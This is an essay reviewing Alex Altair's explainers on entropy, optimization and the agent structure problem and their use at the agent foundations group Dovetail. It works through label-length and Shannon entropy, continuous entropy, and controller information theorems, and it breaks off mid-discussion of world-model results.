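# Alex Altair's explanatory writing on entropy, optimization and agency, and its use at Dovetail

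## Who the explainers were written for, and why

Alex Altair is an AI safety researcher who leads Dovetail, a small group working on the mathematics of agents. Much of his published writing consists of explainers, which clarify existing ideas and report no new results. They appear on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, mathematics and artificial intelligence, and the central ones concern entropy, a quantity that physicists and communication engineers introduce differently. Dovetail's *Contributors* page lists his earlier positions: fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that did much of the early theoretical work on AI risk; scholar at MATS, a training programme for safety researchers; and project lead at AI Safety Camp, where volunteers form temporary research teams. He has worked independently since the beginning of 2022. In *My research agenda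 in agent foundations*, online by November 2023, Altair compares the stage of that work to the start of a PhD and estimates that his own mathematics is at the level of someone about half a semester into graduate school.

Agent foundations is research that tries to describe mathematically what agents are and how they must behave or be built. An agent here is, loosely, something that uses a model of its surroundings to bring about outcomes it prefers. Altair hopes for a theory that would do for agents what Newton's *Principia* did for moving bodies, or what the theory of computation did for the limits of computers. The entry *Agent foundations* on the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong for technical safety work, lists typical puzzles, such as how a mind can reason about a world too large to consider in full. According to the entry, some researchers think AI safety depends on resolving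 such confusions, while others prefer more conventional approaches. Altair favors theory because people may get only one chance to build a very powerful system safely, which limits how much they can learn by trial. His agenda concentrates on optimization and leaves decision theory and game theory mostly to others.

Dovetail calls itself an agent foundations research group. Altair runs it with Alfred Harwood, who has a doctorate in physics. According to Altair's *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, the group grew out of an AI Safety Camp project, and it takes on fellows for limited periods. Dovetail's *Our research agenda* gives the group's aim as to "deconfuse" researchers about AI and help give the field a shared framework. The field still lacks one, which affects how the group's texts should be read. In *About this wiki*, Altair asks readers to treat what the group's wiki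 says about agents and optimization as opinion, and what it says about established mathematics as uncontroversial. The entropy posts contain both, since they interpret standard results in an unusual way.

### States, macrostates and bits

The explainers rest on a few ideas that readers can understand without physics. A state is one complete way a system can be. A Rubik's Cube has about 43 quintillion (4.3 × 10¹⁹) states, one for each arrangement of the coloured pieces that turning can produce. The state of a gas in a box is the position and velocity of every particle, which nobody could ever find out.

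A macrostate is a set of states. For a Rubik's Cube, "one quarter turn away from solved" is a macrostate with twelve members, because each of the six faces can turn in two directions. "At least one face solved" is a macrostate with far more members. Any set of states qualifies, but people usually pick sets whose members share something observable. For example, you can identify a gas's macrostate by reading a thermometer, but a huge number of particle arrangements are consistent with that reading.

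Altair uses the children's game *Guess Who?* to measure how much is left open. Each player tries to identify the opponent's card by asking yes-or-no questions. Suppose there are eight cards, all equally likely. A question that splits them evenly leaves four, the next leaves two, and the third leaves one. Each halving is worth one bit, so picking out one card among eight takes three bits. The base-2 logarithm, written log₂, gives the number of halvings, so log₂ 8 = 3 because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Every extra question doubles the number of cards a player can tell apart, so a thousand cards need about ten questions and a million about twenty. The whole cube has 43 quintillion arrangements, and log₂ of that number is about 65.2, so identifying one arrangement takes about 65 well-chosen questions.

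Most numbers are not powers of two, so their base-2 logarithms are not whole numbers. For the twelve states one turn from solved, log₂ 12 is about 3.58. A player can only ask whole questions, so one who splits the twelve states as evenly as possible will sometimes need three questions and sometimes four, with an average of 3.67. If the player has to identify many such cubes and can ask about all of them at once, the average per cube approaches log₂ 12 as the number of cubes grows.

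Altair defines entropy as the number of bits needed to distinguish a state from the others in a set. *Introduction to abstract entropy*, the October 2022 post that gives this definition, explains that these bits depend on the other states the system could have been in and are not small objects stored inside it. If a certain switch is on in half of a system's possible states and off in the other half, one can fairly say that the switch holds a bit. If it is on in 99% of the states, the same switch holds much less than one bit. Altair also describes a box of balls whose states differ only in the number of balls. Whether that number is even or odd divides the states in half and so counts as a bit, but the bit has no location, and removing any ball flips it.

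### From optimization to entropy

Altair came to entropy through his work on optimization, which his agenda describes as the steering of a system's state into a smaller region of its possible states. He wanted a formal definition of optimization, and entropy was relevant because a smaller region contains fewer states, so it takes fewer bits to single one out. Someone who can solve a Rubik's Cube from any starting position takes it from a macrostate of 43 quintillion states to a macrostate of one, which reduces the number of bits from about 65 to zero. *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, a 2025 post co-written by a Dovetail contributor, gives more familiar examples, such as building materials that may be scattered in any number of places before work starts but end up in the narrow range of arrangements that match the architect's plan.

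Altair therefore summarizes optimization, in a footnote, as a decrease in entropy, though he warns there that the phrase is "hiding innumerable subtleties". One is that a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley also ends up in a smaller region than the one it might have started from, yet few people would call it an optimizer in the sense that worries AI researchers. The agenda's test cases include a ball rolling down a hill, a bottle cap, biological evolution and the entire universe, and any proposed definition has to classify each of them sensibly.

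Because of this link, Altair needed to understand entropy properly, and he found the textbooks, Wikipedia and popular explanations "so poor" that he decided to write the missing prerequisite himself. He names no book, so nobody can check his general verdict on their quality. His more specific criticism, that each source explains only the version its own field uses, is easier to believe. Students of engines usually meet entropy through heat and students of communication through random variables, and neither starting point helps much with describing how a system is steered in general. Altair's definition requires only a set of states and a way of telling them apart, so it applies even to a Rubik's Cube, which has no temperature and no law of motion.

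The explainers were also partly a research tool for Altair. In the agenda, he lists "deconfusing others" among his research methods, directly after deconfusing himself, because he thinks explaining an idea exposes the gaps in your own understanding of it. He adds that if you can never persuade other people that your understanding is valid, you may still be wrong even though you no longer feel confused.

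### The order of the writing

Altair was writing explainers before the research programme began. Luke Muehlhauser, another LessWrong writer, had started a beginners' tutorial on Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis and favours the ones with short programs. Muehlhauser ran out of time, posted the fragment as *Intuitive Explanation of Solomonoff Induction* and asked for volunteers to complete it. Altair did so in *An Intuitive Explanation of Solomonoff Induction*, the earliest of the explainers. The task was to make existing technical tutorials readable by a wider audience, and much of Altair's later writing does the same.

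Altair published the first of his entropy posts, *Introduction to abstract entropy*, on 20 October 2022, during his first year of independent research. On 10 December he followed it with a primer on dynamical systems, to add the element of time that the first post had left out. A dynamical system is a set of states and a rule that moves the system from one state to the next. *Dealing with infinite entropy*, which extends the definition of entropy to quantities that vary continuously, came out on 1 March 2023.

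All three explainers predate Dovetail. Altair first called for fellows on 21 September 2024, and in his agenda, written between the entropy posts and that call, he says that he had no advisors or teammates. He wrote the explainers for LessWrong's readers in general. In the introduction, he addresses people who half-remember some facts about entropy and may find them hard to reconcile with the new account. In the site's annual review of 2022 posts, Altair recommended his own as "timeless" and as an example of what people want to see on LessWrong besides AI. The introduction and its sequel became training material only after he had written them, and Dovetail now includes both in its list of publications, *Our Writings*.

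The later texts are for a narrower audience. In April 2024 Altair published a post on the agent structure problem, the question of when agent-like behavior implies agent-like internal structure. *Types of systems that could be useful for agent foundations*, from November 2025, is a short guide to four branches of mathematics that describe things happening over time. Altair wrote it for his "former self from a few years ago" and says that it may not help anybody else. In it he also says that whether a system's time and states are discrete or continuous, which is how he sorted systems in the 2022 primer, is a less important distinction. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, by Alfred Harwood and Altair, followed a month later. It explains a theorem by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd about how much information a controller needs, and is the first of these explainers to relate entropy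 and agents in a single inequality.

The same narrowing appears in readers' votes. By mid-2026 the introduction had 252 points and 78 comments, the highest score in LessWrong's *Entropy* listing. The sequel had 76 points and nine comments, and the guide to the theorem had 31 points and no comments. Points measure approval rather than learning, and an opening post nearly always outdraws what follows it. Still, most people who came across Altair's account of entropy probably read only the first instalment.

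### What the series left out

In the first instalment, Altair leaves three subjects for later: entropy for continuous quantities; the source and exact limits of the second law of thermodynamics, which says roughly that the entropy of a closed system tends to increase; and the relation between the abstract definition and the various named entropies. He also promises, in passing, posts on temperature and on order. He suspects that order is the same thing as Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string.

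Of the promised follow-ups, only the post on continuous quantities was clearly published, and in it Altair promised a longer, more detailed post with the derivations. As of June 2026, the Entropy listing on LessWrong showed neither that detailed post nor anything by Altair on the second law, the named entropies or order. The listing depends on people tagging posts, so it could be missing some, but the series appears to have stopped in March 2023.

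The promise about named entropies is partly kept, because the introduction shows how its definition leads to Shannon's entropy, the version used in information theory. It has only a few paragraphs on order. Aram Ebtekar posted on a closely related subject in February 2025, in "Thermodynamic entropy = Kolmogorov complexity", which links back to Altair's introduction. The most serious gap is the second law. The introduction covers only systems at rest, and the primer supplies the tools for describing motion, but the post that was to combine them and explain why entropy tends to rise, and when it need not, is missing. Optimization lowers entropy, so readers who come to the series to understand optimization have to look elsewhere for an explanation of the tendency it works against.

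Altair posted *Subscribe to my Inkhaven feed!* in October 2025, before a month-long retreat where residents publish something every day. In it he writes that laying out a complete understanding of a subject is effectively the same as writing a book. Almost every time he tries, he gives up partway and publishes nothing. He illustrates the problem with a diagram from logic, an intricate lattice. The whole lattice stands for everything he wanted to say in the entropy sequence, and a small piece from its centre stands for what the first post said. His personal blog had fifteen posts in eleven years.

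### The manner of teaching

In the posts that did appear, Altair consistently chooses an everyday example and keeps it while the mathematics changes. Altair first uses *Guess Who?* to show that finding one card among equally likely ones takes a fixed number of questions. Probability comes in when a friend turns out to favour the card named Susan, which makes "Is your card Susan?" the best opening question. In the sequel, the number of cards grows without limit until the game becomes guessing a real number between 0 and 1, and no finite number of questions is enough. The reader already knows the game by then, so there is only one new difficulty to deal with.

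Altair gives equations less room. He keeps a derivation when the structure of the equations helped him understand the concept, and says that none is meant as a rigorous proof. He tells readers who dislike equations that they can follow the prose as long as they understand logarithms. The sequel simplifies several of its formulas and leaves the full argument to the detailed post. That was reasonable while the detailed post was on its way. Without that post, a reader who wants to check the continuous case has to reconstruct some of the steps or find them in a textbook, although the series was meant to improve on textbooks.

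In the introduction, Altair also says that he is "not an expert in any of the relevant sub-fields" and thanks ten people, some of whom know more mathematics and physics than he does, for commenting on drafts. Readers continued to check his work in public after publication. Under *Dealing with infinite entropy*, one queried a missing factor of two, and another asked why anyone should believe that the world has infinitely many states when an enormous but finite number would fit the same observations. A third replied that the mathematics is useful even if the world is grainy at a scale far below anything we can measure, because treating it as continuous lets us reason without knowing the size of the grains.

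## Does entropy belong to a single state or to a distribution?

Altair's definition assigns an entropy to each individual state and doesn't require probabilities. Information theory textbooks usually define entropy as an average over a probability distribution. The number of bits in Altair's definition depends on how you tell the states apart, and *Introduction to abstract entropy* describes two methods that give different results.

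### Labels and questions

One method is to give each state a label made of 0s and 1s, using up the shortest labels first. One state gets the empty label, which has no symbols at all. Two states get one symbol (0 or 1), four get two symbols, eight get three, and so on. The entropy of a state is the length of its label. With 31 states, the labels run up to four symbols and their lengths add up to 0 + 2 + 8 + 24 + 64 = 98, so the average is 98/31, or about 3.16 bits. Whenever the number of states N is one less than a power of two, the average is

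log(N + 1) − 2 + log(N + 1)/N

where log means the base-2 logarithm, here and below. For 31 states that is 5 − 2 + 5/31. The last term shrinks as N grows, so the average for a large set is about two bits less than log N.

The other method is to ask yes-or-no questions, as in *Guess Who?*. Singling out one of 31 equally likely cards this way takes about log 31 = 4.95 bits, nearly two more than the labels use, even though halving the cards each time is the best way to ask. Altair's explanation is that the labels carry extra information by where they end. Suppose you discover a label by asking for one symbol at a time, and the first symbol is 0. You still need to know whether the label ends there, and a yes-or-no answer about the next symbol can't tell you that. You would need a third possible answer, "all done". Someone who receives the whole label at once, written on a card, can see where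 it stops.

Specialists in data compression study both quantities. According to *Discrete Layered Entropy, Conditional Compression and a Tighter Strong Functional Representation Lemma* (2025), using the shortest labels first gives the lowest possible average length when the only requirement is that labels differ. *Lossless Data Compression at Finite Blocklengths* (2012) proves that the saving per symbol approaches zero as the message gets longer. Altair ignores the two-bit difference for large sets. The figure of 65.2 bits for a random Rubik's Cube state is the question count, and the shortest possible labels would average about 63.3 bits.

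The labels also explain why low-entropy states are rare. Fewer than 2⁵⁵ labels have under 55 symbols, so only about one cube state in 1,200 can have a label that short, however the labels are assigned. Altair thinks the shortage of short labels is the whole reason, though people tend to look for a deeper one, perhaps something about our universe. Low entropy is associated with order because people like to give the short labels to states they care about, such as the solved cube. Someone fond of a particular scrambled pattern could give it the empty label instead.

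The entropy of a single state therefore depends heavily on the method. Suppose a cube is one quarter turn from solved. If the solved cube gets the empty label and the twelve one-turn states get the next shortest labels, this cube's label has one, two or three symbols. If you identify the state by asking questions instead, you need 3.58 bits when you already know the cube is one turn away, and 65.2 when you know nothing about it. Altair acknowledges that entropy is "subjective" in this sense, but points out that the number is fixed once people agree on a method.

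He also suggests using the number of moves from solved as a cube's entropy, which would give this cube an entropy of one. Counting moves is a sensible way to decide which states get the shorter labels, but it does not give the lengths of those labels in bits. Twelve states are one move from solved, and only two states can have a one-bit label. Each move is a choice among twelve turns, so writing down a route of 26 turns, the most that any cube needs, takes about 93 bits. That is more than the 65 needed to name the state directly, because many routes lead to the same state.

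Negentropy is the maximum possible entropy minus the entropy of a state or macrostate. A 3 KB file that can be compressed to 1 KB without losing information has about 1 KB of entropy and 2 KB of negentropy.

### From questions to Shannon entropy

Probability matters once some cards are more likely than others. Suppose there are four cards and your friend picks Susan half the time. The best questions now split the remaining probability in half, rather than the remaining cards. If you write 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the answers give each card a label:

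| Card | Probability | Label | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susan | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Second card | 1/4 | 01 | 2 |
| Third card | 1/8 | 001 | 3 |
| Fourth card | 1/8 | 000 | 3 |

The average length is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits, compared with 2 bits if you ignored your friend's habits. No label is the beginning of another, so this is a prefix code. A player who hears "yes" to the first question knows the label is complete, so nobody needs an "all done" signal.

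The prefix rule has a cost, and Shannon's formula follows from it. Once Susan has the label 1, no other label can start with 1, so Susan's label uses up half of all possible sequences of answers. A label of two symbols uses up a quarter, and a label of length l uses up 2⁻ˡ. These shares cannot add up to more than 1. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses calculus to find the lengths that give the smallest average within that limit. The solution is to make each state's share equal to its probability p, so that its label has length log(1/p). The average length is then

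H = Σ p log(1/p)

which is Shannon entropy. Altair puts the same result in terms of halvings: a state gets one bit for each halving needed to go from 1 down to its probability.

Real labels have whole numbers of symbols, so they can reach this average only when every probability is a power of ½. *Single-shot lossy compression* (2026) gives the general limits: the best prefix code has an average length between H and H + 1, while the best labelling without the prefix rule averages at most H. In the four-card game, dropping the rule would allow the labels "empty", 0, 1 and 00, with an average of only 0.625 bits. So Shannon entropy is the smallest average number of bits that could distinguish the states only when labels must also show where they end. Altair accepts both numbers as kinds of entropy, because both count bits used to tell states apart.

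### The objection to the name

In the comments on the post, Adam Scherlis agreed that Altair had found the right abstract idea but thought he had "named the wrong part of it entropy". According to Scherlis, people in many fields care about log(1/p) for an individual state, but they call it other names, such as "surprisal", and reserve "entropy" for the average over the whole distribution. Readers who learned from Altair that distributions have an "average entropy" would find it called just "entropy" in textbooks.

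Altair replied that an average usually keeps the name of the thing averaged, just as an average height is still a height. Scherlis answered that a person's height stays the same whichever group you average over, whereas log(1/p) changes with the distribution. In the four-card example, the labels suit a friend who favours Susan. If the friend starts choosing cards at random, the same labels average 2.25 bits, although the entropy of four equally likely cards is 2 bits. Information theorists call the larger number the cross-entropy, which is the average length of labels designed for one distribution when the states come from another. Averaging label lengths gives the entropy only if the labels fit the distribution. Altair said that this was consistent with his account, in which people can choose labels freely and the usual entropy is the *minimum* average length. Scherlis admitted that he had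 missed this on a first reading.

The disagreement depended mainly on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. It is defined for a single string, involves no probabilities, and is sometimes called "algorithmic entropy". Altair wanted one definition to cover both this and Shannon's average. Scherlis had not realized that and said it changed a lot, though he still did not think it justified the mismatch with ordinary usage. Altair said he was very open to renaming the single-state quantity, since people nearly always mean the minimum average by "entropy". His favourite alternative was "description length", but the post still has the original wording.

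Nate Soares of MIRI praised the post as the work of someone who had understood a muddled subject thoroughly. He called the choice of name "a bold move" and was not sure he would have made it himself. In an exchange with Scherlis, he first wanted plain "entropy" to include cross-entropy whenever the context made the second distribution clear. He then proposed naming both distributions when they differ, as in "the P-entropy of Q", and saying just "the entropy of P" when they are the same, which Scherlis liked. Soares also criticized Kolmogorov complexity for counting only the shortest program. In his view, a state that five three-bit programs can produce is simpler than a state with a single two-bit program. For finite descriptions, however, counting all the programs changes the result by at most a constant.

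### Single-state entropy in physics

Scherlis's claim about usage is too strong. Physicists in stochastic thermodynamics, which studies small systems pushed around by random collisions, use "entropy" for exactly the quantity he had in mind. In *Entropy production along a stochastic trajectory and an integral fluctuation theorem*, Seifert defines the entropy of a single particle's path at each moment as −ln p(x), which is log(1/p) with a different base. Averaging this over all paths gives the usual entropy of the distribution, as *Stochastic thermodynamics* (2007) points out.

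An older example is the Boltzmann entropy, which is the logarithm of the size of the macrostate containing the system's actual state. Altair uses the same rule for gases. Goldstein, Lebowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics*, compare this with the Gibbs entropy, the physicists' version of Shannon's average. They argue that a gas has a definite state but does not "have" a probability distribution, so it is often unclear which distribution to use. The Gibbs entropy also stays constant if the distribution follows the exact laws of motion, which makes it a poor candidate for the quantity that rises under the second law. In equilibrium the two entropies agree almost exactly, so the choice matters mostly for systems that are still changing.

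Physicists have not settled this question. *Information, order, complexity, and entropy in materials including biological systems* (2026) asks whether the entropy of a piece of glass belongs to that sample or to the class of glasses it comes from, since it seems odd for a sample's entropy to depend on arrangements it never takes.

The best support for Altair comes from Aram Ebtekar's post "Thermodynamic entropy = Kolmogorov complexity", which introduces research that Ebtekar and Hutter published as *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* (2023). They divide a system's possible positions and momenta into small cells and define the entropy of a cell x as

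S(x) = K(x) + log π(x)

where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that describes the cell and π(x) is the cell's volume. If all the cells are the same size, only K(x) matters. The definition needs no macrostates and no probabilities. To show why this is useful, they imagine a robot that flips a hidden coin to decide whether to drain its battery. The Gibbs-Shannon entropy suggests that the battery can do about half a charge of work, which is correct on average but wrong in every actual case. K(x) gives the right answer for the battery as it is, full or empty. Averaged over a distribution, Kolmogorov complexity also matches Shannon entropy to within a constant, provided the program gets the distribution as an input.

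That is good evidence that entropy can be a property of one state, but it does not support Altair's freedom to choose the labels. In his scheme, a state that spells out the digits of π gets a long label unless somebody chooses to give it a short one, but it has a short program regardless of anyone's choice. K(x) still depends slightly on the choice of computer. Even if translating between two computers took a 12-gigabyte program, the resulting entropies would differ by less than a trillionth of a joule per kelvin, which is negligible for any object large enough to see.

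Entropy defined by freely chosen labels may also not obey a second law. No program can calculate K(x) in general, or even prove that a particular state's value is very high. Ebtekar and Hutter argue that the second law depends on this limit. If a short program could find a high-entropy state, it could produce that state and later use the same calculation to erase it, lowering the entropy again with almost no compensating increase elsewhere. Label lengths that anyone can look up, like those in Altair's cube example, seem to allow this.

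Physicists who assign entropy to single states always have something that fixes its value, such as a division into macrostates, a probability distribution or a standard computer. Altair's definition leaves that choice open, so it covers many cases, but "the entropy of this state" means little until someone specifies that choice. His usage has better precedents than Scherlis acknowledged, though "description length" would have been clearer for beginners.

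The two positions may also be closer than they look. In *Algorithmic Thermodynamics*, the mathematical physicist John Baez (2023) treats Kolmogorov complexity as a special case of the entropy of a distribution, up to a bounded error.

### Continuous states

Everything so far assumes separate states that you can list. A real number has infinite entropy because no finite number of questions can single it out. In *Dealing with infinite entropy*, Altair looks for a finite quantity that still lets us compare such states.

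He starts by halving probability again. Find the point on the number line with half the probability on each side, and write 0 if your number is to the left of it and 1 if it is to the right. Then halve the probability on that side, and continue. You never reach the exact number, but you can get as close as you like with finitely many questions, and you need fewer of them where the probability density p(x) is high. The number of halvings that narrows things down to an interval of length 1, if the density were p(x) everywhere, is

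h(x) = log(1/p(x))

Suppose the density is 0.25. A uniform distribution with that density is 4 units wide, because its total probability must be 1. Halving 4 units twice leaves 1 unit, so h is 2 bits. A density of 1 gives 0 bits. A density of 2 gives −1 bit, because the uniform distribution is half a unit wide and has to be doubled to reach 1 unit. The average of h(x) over the distribution is the differential entropy.

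A negative number of bits suggests that h does not count questions in the ordinary sense. The value of h also depends on the units. A density of 0.25 per metre gives 2 bits, but the same density is 0.0025 per centimetre, which gives about 8.6 bits. The difference in h between two distributions stays the same when the units change, because h changes by the same amount for both. That difference may change if a different variable is used, such as the area of squares instead of their side length.

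Altair's other approach is to replace the continuous distribution with n separate points, calculate the ordinary entropy, and let n grow. He states that the result always has the form

H = h + M + lim log n

where M is a finite term that depends on how you place the points. Only log n becomes infinite, and it is the same for every distribution. Altair concludes that you can subtract one infinite entropy from another and get a finite answer, and that the M terms cancel too if you take the limit in the same way for both distributions.

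Whether they cancel depends on what "the same way" means. A distribution spread evenly from 0 to 4 has a differential entropy of 2 bits, and one spread evenly from 0 to 1 has a differential entropy of 0 bits. If we use the same n evenly spaced points between 0 and 4 for both, the wide distribution covers all n points and has entropy log n. The narrow one covers a quarter of them and has entropy log n − 2. M is −2 in both cases, so it cancels and leaves the expected difference of 2 bits.

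In a footnote, Altair also allows a different procedure, in which every point has the same probability, 1/n, and the points are closer together where the density is higher. Both distributions then have n equally likely points and an entropy of log n, so the difference between their entropies is zero, as it would be for any pair of distributions. Here M equals −h, so it cancels the term that was supposed to distinguish them. Altair writes that M does not depend on p, with a footnote making an exception for averages, but under this procedure it depends on p at every point.

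In general, M is the logarithm of the density of points, measured as the fraction of all points per unit of length. If two distributions share the same points, M cancels when you compare them at one value of x. It also cancels in the averages if the points are evenly spaced, but usually not if they are unevenly spaced, because the two distributions weight regions differently. Altair mentions a "subtlety" about averages and leaves it for later. The physicist Edwin Jaynes had already dealt with the problem by keeping the density of points in the formula for continuous entropy.

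Altair compares infinite entropies to skyscrapers whose residents have never seen the ground but can still see which roof is higher. The analogy works if every building has floors of the same height, which the mathematics alone does not guarantee. The precision of the instrument can set the floor height for a measurement, and physics provides a natural choice for particles. Baez (2024) explains in *What Is Entropy?* that Planck's constant gives a unit of volume for combinations of position and momentum. With that unit, hydrogen gas at room temperature and pressure has a finite entropy of about 23 bits per molecule.

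## Does steering the world require a model of it?

Altair's account of optimization puts no condition on how the steering happens. It covers both a person solving a Rubik's Cube, who has to look at the cube, and a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley, which needs no information about the valley. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair suggests that an optimizing process that succeeds in a wide range of worlds would have to be like the person, building a model of the world it is in and choosing its actions accordingly. He then asks how anyone could prove this.

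### The agent structure problem

Scott Garrabrant and John Wentworth had already posed versions of this question. Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behavior implies agent-like architecture. In 2022, Wentworth asked whether a system that steers distant parts of the world into a small share of their possible states must contain a model of the world and a process that searches for plans. Altair led a team of six at AI Safety Camp in early 2024 to make the question more precise, and he described their progress in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*.

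Altair's working hypothesis is that an agent has three parts. A world model starts uninformed and improves with observations, a planning module proposes actions and uses the model to predict their results, and a representation of values determines which result is preferred. He uses "policy" for anything that receives observations and produces actions, whether or not it has these parts.

Suppose you take a large collection of policies and run each one in a large collection of environments. At each step the policy receives an observation, updates its memory and acts. The environment then changes state and produces the next observation. After a certain time, you give each policy a single score for how well it did across all the environments. Altair thinks expected utility is the most natural score, though he suspects a bare ranking of the environment's states might be enough. You discard every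 policy that scores below some threshold and look inside the rest.

The environments have to vary. If they were all mazes without loops, a policy of keeping to the left wall would always find the exit without using a model of anything.

Even in varied environments, a policy could succeed by being an enormous look-up table that lists an action for every possible sequence of observations. Nothing in such a table could count as a model or a planner. With two possible observations per step, the table needs about a million rows for step 20 alone and about a billion for step 30. Altair therefore also discards policies whose descriptions are too long. He hopes that a policy can be both short and successful only by compressing the table, and that the compressed version has agent structure. The length limit must still allow at least one real agent, because very short programs perform badly.

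The last ingredient is a measure of agent structure, on which a look-up table might score zero and an ideal agent the maximum. Altair would like a formula that uses a machine learning model's size, running time and performance to calculate the least agent structure the model could have. Ideally, that minimum would rise as the model runs for longer, performs closer to the ideal and has a shorter description.

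This is not a theorem, and Altair says it is not even a conjecture. A conjecture must be either true or false, and he has not yet defined most of the quantities involved, including agent structure. He would find a disproof as exciting as a proof.

### Blind and sighted controllers

The Touchette-Lloyd theorem addresses a much smaller question, and Harwood and Altair present it in their December 2025 guide as a step towards the larger one. The world starts in a state X, a controller takes one action A, and the world moves to a new state Y, possibly with some randomness. Success means lowering the Shannon entropy of the state, measured by ΔH = H(X) − H(Y). The mutual information I(X;A) stands in for modelling. It is the average number of bits of information that the action provides about the starting state.

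A blind controller acts without any information about the state, so the mutual information between its action and the state is zero. A sighted controller's action depends on the state. Earplugs are blind because they muffle every sound in the same way, while noise-cancelling headphones are sighted because they measure the incoming sound and produce its inverse.

The smallest example has a single fair bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The controller can leave the bit alone or flip it. A blind controller can't reduce the entropy, because whether it always leaves the bit, always flips it or tosses a coin to decide, the result is still 0 half the time and 1 half the time. A controller that sees the bit can leave a 0 and flip a 1, so the result is always 0 and the entropy falls from one bit to zero. The original bit can be worked out from the action, so the mutual information between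 them is also one bit. If the controller's sensor misreads the bit 11% of the time, the entropy reduction and the mutual information are each only half a bit.

The theorem covers any finite number of states and any dynamics:

ΔH ≤ B + I(X;A)

B is the largest entropy reduction that any blind controller could achieve from any starting distribution. A controller that reduces entropy by a larger amount, ΔH, must share at least ΔH − B bits of mutual information with its environment.

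The proof groups together all the occasions on which the controller takes the same action, such as "flip". Within that group, it does exactly what a blind controller that always flips would do, although the starting states have a different distribution. The entropy reduction within each group therefore cannot exceed B, and averaging over the groups gives

H(X|A) − H(Y|A) ≤ B

where H(X|A) is the entropy left in X once you know the action. By definition, H(X|A) equals H(X) − I(X;A). Knowing the action cannot raise the entropy of Y on average, so H(Y) is at least H(Y|A). Substituting both facts gives the theorem.

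The grouping also explains why B has to allow any starting distribution, a point that Harwood and Altair say took them a long time to appreciate. Suppose a controller has to name a five-bit string. A correct answer turns the string into 00000, and a wrong one replaces it with one of the other 31 strings at random. If the string is equally likely to be either of two candidates, an informed controller uses one bit of information to remove one bit of entropy. The best blind guess is right only half the time, and entropy rises by about 2.48 bits. If B were the best blind result from this particular start, the theorem would limit the informed controller to removing about −1.48 bits, when it actually removes one. But a blind controller that starts from one known string can keep the entropy at zero, so B is zero and the limit is one bit.

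### How much the theorem supports the conjecture

The theorem distinguishes cases that Altair's definition of optimization treats alike. The ball in the valley reduces entropy without any controller, and a bottle cap keeps water in however the water moves. Neither needs information, so B accounts for both. For the cube, a whole sequence of turns counts as one action. Any fixed sequence maps the cube's states one to one, so somebody turning the faces without looking can never reduce the entropy, and B is zero. Reliably solving random scrambles removes 65.2 bits of entropy, so the solver's turns must carry at least 65.2 bits of information about the scramble.

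You can draw this conclusion without inspecting the solver or assuming that it is rational. Altair wanted this kind of inference, from what an optimizer achieves to a fact about the optimizer.

In the one-bit example, however, a wire from the sensor to the switch would be enough, and a wire cannot predict anything. Harwood and Altair think mutual information is probably necessary for a world model but not sufficient. Mutual information does not guarantee success either. If a wrong answer in the string game left the string unchanged, a controller that saw all five bits and always named the opposite string would have five bits of information but would not reduce the entropy.

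The theorem's lower bound on a controller's information can also be far below the actual amount. In this gentler version of the game, B is one bit, because if the string is equally likely to start as 00000 or 11111, a blind controller that always guesses 11111 always finishes with 00000. A controller that sees four bits of a random string and guesses the fifth lowers the entropy from 5 bits to 2.83. The theorem then guarantees only that the controller has at least 1.17 bits of information, when it has four. Seeing the fifth bit as well removes the remaining 2.83 bits of entropy. One more bit of information can therefore remove more than one bit of entropy, which is consistent with the theorem because it limits only the total reduction.

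Wentworth had asked how much optimization a single bit of observation could make possible, and passwords show that the answer can be very large. Suppose a 50-bit password lets a controller erase a million random bits. A blind controller may start in a world where its guess is right, so B is already a million bits. The theorem therefore gives no evidence that a controller knows the password, even if it erases the million bits every time.

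### Reaching a goal

Low entropy is also a poor measure of success. Suppose it rains half the time, and a person succeeds by going out with an umbrella when it rains or without one when it is dry. Staying at home always fails. A person who checks the weather always succeeds, which removes one bit of entropy. Staying at home also removes one bit, because failure is then certain. B is therefore one bit, and the theorem cannot show that the successful person checked anything.

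Replacing entropy with an average score does not fix this. Some combination of starting state and action gives the largest possible improvement. A blind controller that can choose its starting distribution can always use that combination, so no sighted controller can beat it.

In 2026 a Dovetail fellow, with significant help from GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the proofs, found a version that works. The goal is now a probability distribution over outcomes, and this distribution can depend on the circumstances. It doesn't need to have low entropy. A good poker player, for example, has to mix bluffs and folds unpredictably. The loss L is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the goal and the actual distribution of outcomes. This is the average number of extra bits you would use if you labelled outcomes drawn from the goal distribution with labels designed for the actual one. If the goal is certain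 success and the controller succeeds with probability p, the loss is log(1/p).

The fellow compares each controller with a "blurred" copy that takes every action equally often overall but ignores the circumstances. The theorem is then

L(blurred) − L(sighted) ≤ I + correction

where I is the mutual information between the controller's actions and the circumstances, and the correction disappears when the sighted controller meets the goal exactly. The theorem assumes finitely many actions, outcomes and circumstances, but both the controller and the environment can behave randomly.

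In the umbrella example, the blurred copy carries an umbrella on half the days, whatever the weather. It succeeds half the time, so its loss is one bit. The person who checks the weather has no loss and must therefore have at least one bit of information. The proof is short when the controller is perfect. Its outcomes match the goal, so the blurred copy's loss measures how much the two controllers' outcomes differ. On this measure, outcomes cannot differ more than the actions that produce them, and the average difference between the actions equals the mutual information.

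This is a better test than entropy reduction for anyone who knows the controller's goal. The fellow also shows how to calculate how well the best uninformed controller could do, provided some action can produce each outcome in the goal. The calculation does not require knowing how the controller chooses its actions.

### Knowing how the world works

The information discussed so far concerns the circumstances the controller faces, but a world model should also predict what each action will do. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, showed that you can recover these predictions from any agent that is good at enough different tasks. They assume an environment with finitely many states, fixed transition probabilities and a route from every state to every other. They also assume that the agent sees the full state and that, for any goal made of up to n successive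 subgoals, it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible policy, where δ is its failure rate.

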